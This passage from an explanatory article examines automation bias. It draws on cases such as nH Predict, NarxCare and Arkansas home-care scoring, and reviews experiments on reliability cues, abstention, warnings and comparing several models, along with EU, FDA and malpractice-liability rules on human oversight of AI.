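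People could appeal to a hearing officer, but they had little basis for a challenge if nobody could explain the score. In 2016 a federal judge found Arkansas's notices inadequate and required better explanations. In 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the program because it had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. He did not rule on whether the hours were right. Arkansas replaced the program in 2019 with a different assessment and a set of standard times for particular tasks. Federal Medicaid rules still give people the right to a hearing when the state cuts their care.

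### Predicted stays in nursing homes

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with past patients. Its developer, naviHealth, became part of UnitedHealth in 2020. Private insurers have used it in Medicare Advantage, under which they provide government-funded cover, mainly to people over 65.

In 2023 the news site STAT described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm predicted that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her savings, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

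STAT later reported that UnitedHealth had told naviHealth's case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Former employees said they had disagreed with some of the resulting decisions, and that managers could discipline or dismiss people who missed the target. If this is accurate, it is the clearest case of staff following an output they doubted, and training them to be more sceptical would have achieved little.

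Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to decide coverage. UnitedHealth denies this. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and medical directors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

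The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appeals that patients won. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals unreviewed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90%. But the low appeal rate doesn't show that the other patients accepted the decision, since many were old, ill and unaware of how to contest it.

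Patients can ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision and then appeal further, eventually to a federal court. Since 2024, Medicare's rules have also required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and not end coverage based on an algorithm's prediction alone. This is hard to enforce if a medical director can approve the predicted date without examining the notes carefully.

Because the insurer benefits financially from shorter stays, it is hard to establish that its leaders trusted the algorithm too much. If they simply believed its predictions, they should be as willing to extend a stay as to shorten one. Investigators could check this by comparing how the insurer responded when doctors wanted more days than the algorithm predicted and when they wanted fewer.

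### Opioid risk scores

NarxCare, the program Pozzi and Santoni de Sio discuss in their argument about displaced testimony, calculates its scores from state records of controlled-drug prescriptions. In 2021 *Wired* reported the case of Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Hospital staff stopped her opioids and sent her home still in pain. Her gynaecologist's practice then dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

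Kathryn eventually found a likely reason for her high score. Her dogs had been ill, and a vet had prescribed them opioids and sedatives, which pharmacies recorded under her name. A short conversation might have cleared this up. The company did not publish its full method, so she could not confirm how much these prescriptions had contributed. The doctors may also have had other reasons that are not in the article.

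The company, now called Bamboo Health, says that clinicians should not base a decision on a score alone. But doctors have reasons to act on a score they doubt. Many states require them to check the prescription records, and a doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score may fear an investigation or a malpractice claim if the patient overdoses. Refusing a patient who needed the drugs is less likely to attract attention. An experiment in which doctors rated the score's accuracy would not detect this, because a doctor who thought a patient was probably safe might still refuse to prescribe.

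Patients can ask for corrections to their prescription records, though the procedure varies by state. They have no general right to appeal against the NarxCare score or to make a doctor prescribe. In 2023 an advocacy group, the Center for U.S. Policy, petitioned the FDA to treat NarxCare as a medical device marketed without authorisation.

### Disability support plans in Australia

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for hundreds of thousands of disabled people. Participants have often had to gather reports from doctors and therapists before planners decided how much support to fund. In September 2025 the government announced that trained assessors would instead use a standard interview called I-CAN to record each person's needs.

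The Guardian reported in December 2025 that a computer program would turn the assessment into a budget and a plan, and that staff would have no discretion to change the result. The change was then due to begin in mid-2026. The government argues that people with similar needs should get similar funding, and that participants should not have to pay for expensive reports. Disability advocates fear that a standard interview will miss unusual needs, and that it will replace the reports that would show what it missed.

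These plans do not show that officials over-trust the program. A government might choose a fixed method because planners are inconsistent, or to limit the scheme's cost, while knowing that some results will be wrong. The rules would then require staff to defer to the program whether or not they trusted it.

The right to contest a plan would therefore be especially important. According to the Guardian, the appeals tribunal would no longer be able to set a person's funding itself, but could send the case back for another assessment. Another assessment would help someone whose assessor had misunderstood an answer, but not someone like Tammy Dobbs, whose answers went into a program that handled her condition incorrectly, because the same program would be used again.

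## Tested ways of reducing over-trust, and the legal pressures around them

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce over-trust among people who, unlike the assessors in Arkansas, are free to disagree with a program. Each has to make people reject wrong advice without making them reject too much good advice.

In the earlier worked example, the clinician gets 90 of every 100 cases right if she always follows the device. Suppose a remedy makes her more sceptical in general, so she keeps her own answer in a quarter of all disagreements, whoever is right. She keeps 2 of the 8 correct answers she would have abandoned but rejects 4.5 of the device's 18 corrections, so her total falls to 87.5. An experimenter who counted only how often she followed wrong advice would report that the remedy had worked.

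### Rating the reliability of each answer

Physicians in Qazi's first trial were still misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's advice, despite their AI training. The same team's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether information about reliability would help. All 72 participants had received AI training. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

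One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), meant to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average from three language models of different families and meant to direct physicians' attention to the doubtful cases.

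Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers all six cases, so it includes any losses from rejecting good advice. If the cues did not change scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, they raised scores on the three with flawed ones by about 15 points. In the first trial, planted errors lowered the overall score by about 14 points, so the cues may have recovered roughly half of the loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

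The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in practice. ChatGPT had not made these errors itself, so the other three models were not especially likely to make them too. Its own mistakes are more likely to involve cases that are also hard for other models. The light could then be green beside a wrong answer, which might make a physician less careful than having no light.

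### Withholding doubtful answers

A program can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong so that people don't follow them, which researchers call selective prediction or abstention. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that people who see no advice will decide as they would have without the program. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

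The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD. A patient may have any combination of these, and each cause has its own standard treatment. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six more with a program that scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful scores.

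The table covers only the conditions the program got wrong and a few correct scores that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not indicate whether the condition was present. The scores still displayed may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Mammography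 readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment also missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

Everyone first treated the three patients without AI, so fatigue may have contributed to the missed treatments later. But fatigue doesn't easily explain why unnecessary treatment was so much less common when the program withheld its scores. The improvement from 50% to 55% is less certain than the drop from 62% to 50%, because the researchers compared each AI group with unaided performance rather than with the other AI group.

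When the program withheld its scores, the 78 clinicians who had already used decision-support software in practice missed 2 percentage points more treatments, and the other 181 missed 13 points more. Experience may have taught the first group what a missing answer means. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians than the others, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

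This experiment can't show how much useful advice a real system would withhold. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score, and only about 11% of the scores they hid were correct. A program that had to estimate its own reliability would show some wrong answers and hide correct ones more often.

Withholding some answers can also affect how people treat the answers they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a first choice, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their minds. One group received advice on every decision, while the other received none on two of the middle four. The researchers measured how often people in each group accepted the AI's advice on the last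 two decisions.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between the two groups, but the five-point fall among people with lower self-rated skill could easily be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think evaluating constant advice tires confident people, who become more receptive when they get less of it. Giving less advice might help specialists such as Küper's dermatologists, who rejected some good advice.

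The result also suggests that people could come to trust a tool more without good reason. The researchers told the second group that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but they chose at random which advice to withhold. The remaining advice was no better than the first group's, yet people who rated their skill highly accepted it more often. All of it was sound, so accepting it did no harm, but the same increase in acceptance could have led to more mistakes if some had been wrong.

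Irritation may explain part of the difference. On two of the middle four decisions, the AI told the first group to choose a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. This may have made confident people less willing to listen afterward.

### Warning people about errors

A warning is easy to add and might persuade people to check automated outputs more often. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). In the first, 175 students imagined that they were clinicians looking for a fictitious disease and judged whether each tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested an answer for 60 samples. Ten of its suggestions were wrong, all on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light. Students could see the evidence against these suggestions in the picture. They then classified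 25 more samples without the AI.

Before they began, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The third experiment, with 243 adults recruited online, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. It also included a group that worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

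| Experiment and group | While the AI was on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 3, AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, AI with a general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3, no AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than students given no information, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI phase. Their advantage over the "80% correct" group was not significant, so there is little evidence that the negative wording worked better. In a second experiment, with 198 people, the general warning reduced errors from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on. In the third experiment, the same warning had almost no benefit during that phase.

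Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning still helped people avoid copying the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. Their reason is that the warned group no longer made significantly more errors than the group without AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this benefit is weak.

In the first experiment, the warnings did no visible harm when the AI was right, since all three groups made about equally few errors. But the task was easy, so students who ignored good advice could still find the right answer on their own, which a radiologist or a blind person might not be able to do.

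The students who received no information made the most errors, even though they later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. They evidently knew that the AI made mistakes, so their main problem was apparently that they did not check the picture carefully enough to catch them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who give their own answer first have to examine the evidence without the AI's influence, and can then see when the AI disagrees with them. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing an AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, people rated the methods that reduced over-reliance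 most the lowest, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists responded differently to an AI's advice if they recorded a provisional answer before seeing it. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, and they found it less useful. They did not take longer.

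This looks like the indiscriminate scepticism in the worked example, which protects people from a poor device but makes them benefit less from a good one. It also fits Xu and colleagues' experiments, where the order seemed to affect deference more than accuracy. Deciding first may be more useful against omission errors, because a radiologist would have to search the whole mammogram before seeing which areas the AI had marked. Neither Buçinca's study of meals nor Fogliato's study of X-rays tested this directly.

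Deciding first is no help, however, to a blind person who cannot read a medicine box without the app.

### Comparing several models' answers

Someone who can't check a description by sight can compare it with other descriptions. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that does this automatically. It generates three descriptions of an image with each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then combines the nine. Where they differ, the combined version might describe a chair as red or pink and show how many descriptions support each colour. A separate summary lists the similarities and differences between the models' descriptions.

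Fifteen blind and low-vision people used the tool with nine difficult images, including blurry photographs, charts and a photo of an outfit. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed unreliable. They heard a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined version and summary for the remaining three.

| Claims that participants flagged | Single description | List of nine | Combined version and summary |
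|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, or impossible to verify from the image | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Not actually unreliable | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Matters of opinion, or irrelevant comments | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

The combined version led to 4.9 times as many flags as a single description. That figure includes false alarms, but their share of all flags fell from 21% to 11%. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description.

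Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, so participants had more errors to find. The 4.9-fold increase therefore doesn't mean they became 4.9 times better at spotting errors. To measure detection, researchers would have to count the errors in each version and calculate the share participants caught.

Comparison also has drawbacks. Participants doubted 13 accurate claims with the combined version and 5 with a single description, and they had more text to listen to. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Chen and colleagues chose images that are difficult for models, so this scepticism was probably justified, but it could be excessive for everyday pictures.

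A more serious weakness is that comparison reveals an error only if the models disagree. Inconsistency prompted 94% of the flags that participants raised with the combined version. If all nine descriptions give the strength of a box of tablets as 200 mg when it is 100 mg, the summary will list 200 mg as a point of agreement. The user may then trust the wrong dose more than if they had heard it only once.

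Shared errors weaken this check, as they do when one app describes several photographs of the same object. If three models each misread 10% of doses independently, a dose they agree on is at least 99.8% likely to be right. The models might instead share some of those errors, for example because a reflection on the label makes all three read the same wrong dose. If this happens in 6% of photographs, and each model still misreads 10% overall with its remaining errors independent, a dose they agree on is only about 93% likely to be right, hardly better than the 90% for a single model.

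Language models share many errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that in one large set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from different companies also shared errors, particularly the larger and more accurate ones. Comparing models is therefore most useful when they make different errors.

### What European law requires

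The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that disciplined staff for overriding a program, as UnitedHealth allegedly did, would have trouble showing that its staff had that authority.

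These rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including access to essential services. A European program like the one that set home-care hours in Arkansas would probably be in this group. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Article 14 probably won't cover most general chatbots or apps that describe photographs, because their developers don't sell them as medical devices.

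Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that requiring awareness may not be enough, because a system's design and the conditions of its use also cause automation bias. The third warning experiment supports their argument. People who had just read that AI can be biased and make mistakes still made errors on 32% of the samples for which its advice was wrong, compared with 4% for people without AI. A developer could show a similar warning and say that users were aware of the problem. Regulators would learn more by asking for a trial that measures how often users follow the system's wrong answers and reject its right ones.

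### How the FDA treats decision-support software

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The image-reading software in the mammography experiments is therefore a device, but a program that suggests treatments from a patient's written records might be exempt.

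In its 2022 guidance on how it interprets these conditions, the FDA argued that the risk of automation bias is greater when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when a clinician has little time to think. In January 2026 the FDA replaced this guidance with a looser version. The agency now generally does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

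The exemption still depends on clinicians being able to review the reasons for a recommendation, but they may not do so. Leroy and colleagues' autism program underlined the sentences behind its suggestions, yet clinicians still made many mistakes when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues found signs that written explanations increased deference among members of the public. A single recommendation may also be easier to follow without thinking than a list, as the 2022 guidance warned. But when only one treatment makes sense, listing implausible alternatives would waste a clinician's time.

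### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Regulators want clinicians to override wrong outputs, but a clinician who overrides a correct one may face more legal trouble than if no AI had been used. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on this by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and decided whether the radiologists were liable.

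| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

A second case involved a missed lung cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

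Bernstein attributes the harsher judgments partly to a belief that AI is almost infallible, which would be over-trust by jurors. But a juror could reasonably take a correct flag as evidence that the abnormality was visible, and the flag also gave the radiologist a specific reason to look again.

The error rate matters because a jury sees only the case that went wrong. In the screening example at the start, the program flagged 108 people, 99 of whom were healthy. A radiologist who correctly dismissed those 99 flags would never face a lawsuit over them, but she might if she dismissed one of the other nine. A juror who knew that most flags were false would better understand why she dismissed it.

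Bernstein's team also tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result would help protect a radiologist from malpractice liability. In a second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 people read about another brain bleed that the radiologist missed and the AI correctly flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

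Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that mock jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read the scan once than the one who read it twice, but the figures work out to 41%. The experiment can't separate the benefit of deciding before seeing the AI's result from that of reading the scan twice. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for extra care. The second reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

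Following AI advice can also help protect a doctor from malpractice liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, surveyed 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' views matter there. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

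| Dose given and AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All three groups rated the same dose higher when the AI had recommended it. Among Americans, the AI's recommendation raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. The difference was not statistically significant for the standard dose among German physicians or for the non-standard dose among the German public. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the same result also gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice they doubt.

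These experiments measured what people thought of short written cases. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents for how AI affects liability in fields such as radiology. The experiments also did not measure whether fear of a lawsuit changes what radiologists do. Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-jury studies, thinks this fear encourages them to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients may then have unnecessary scans after false alarms. A radiologist who orders a scan for fear of a lawsuit may not trust the AI at all, so telling her about its errors would not solve the problem.

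In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The effect on deference would depend on the wording. A law that protected only doctors who followed an AI's wrong advice would give them another reason to defer to the AI, while one that also protected doctors who reasonably disagreed with it would make it safer for them to use their own judgment. The association also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, which would make it easier for a radiologist to show a jury how often the AI's flags are wrong.
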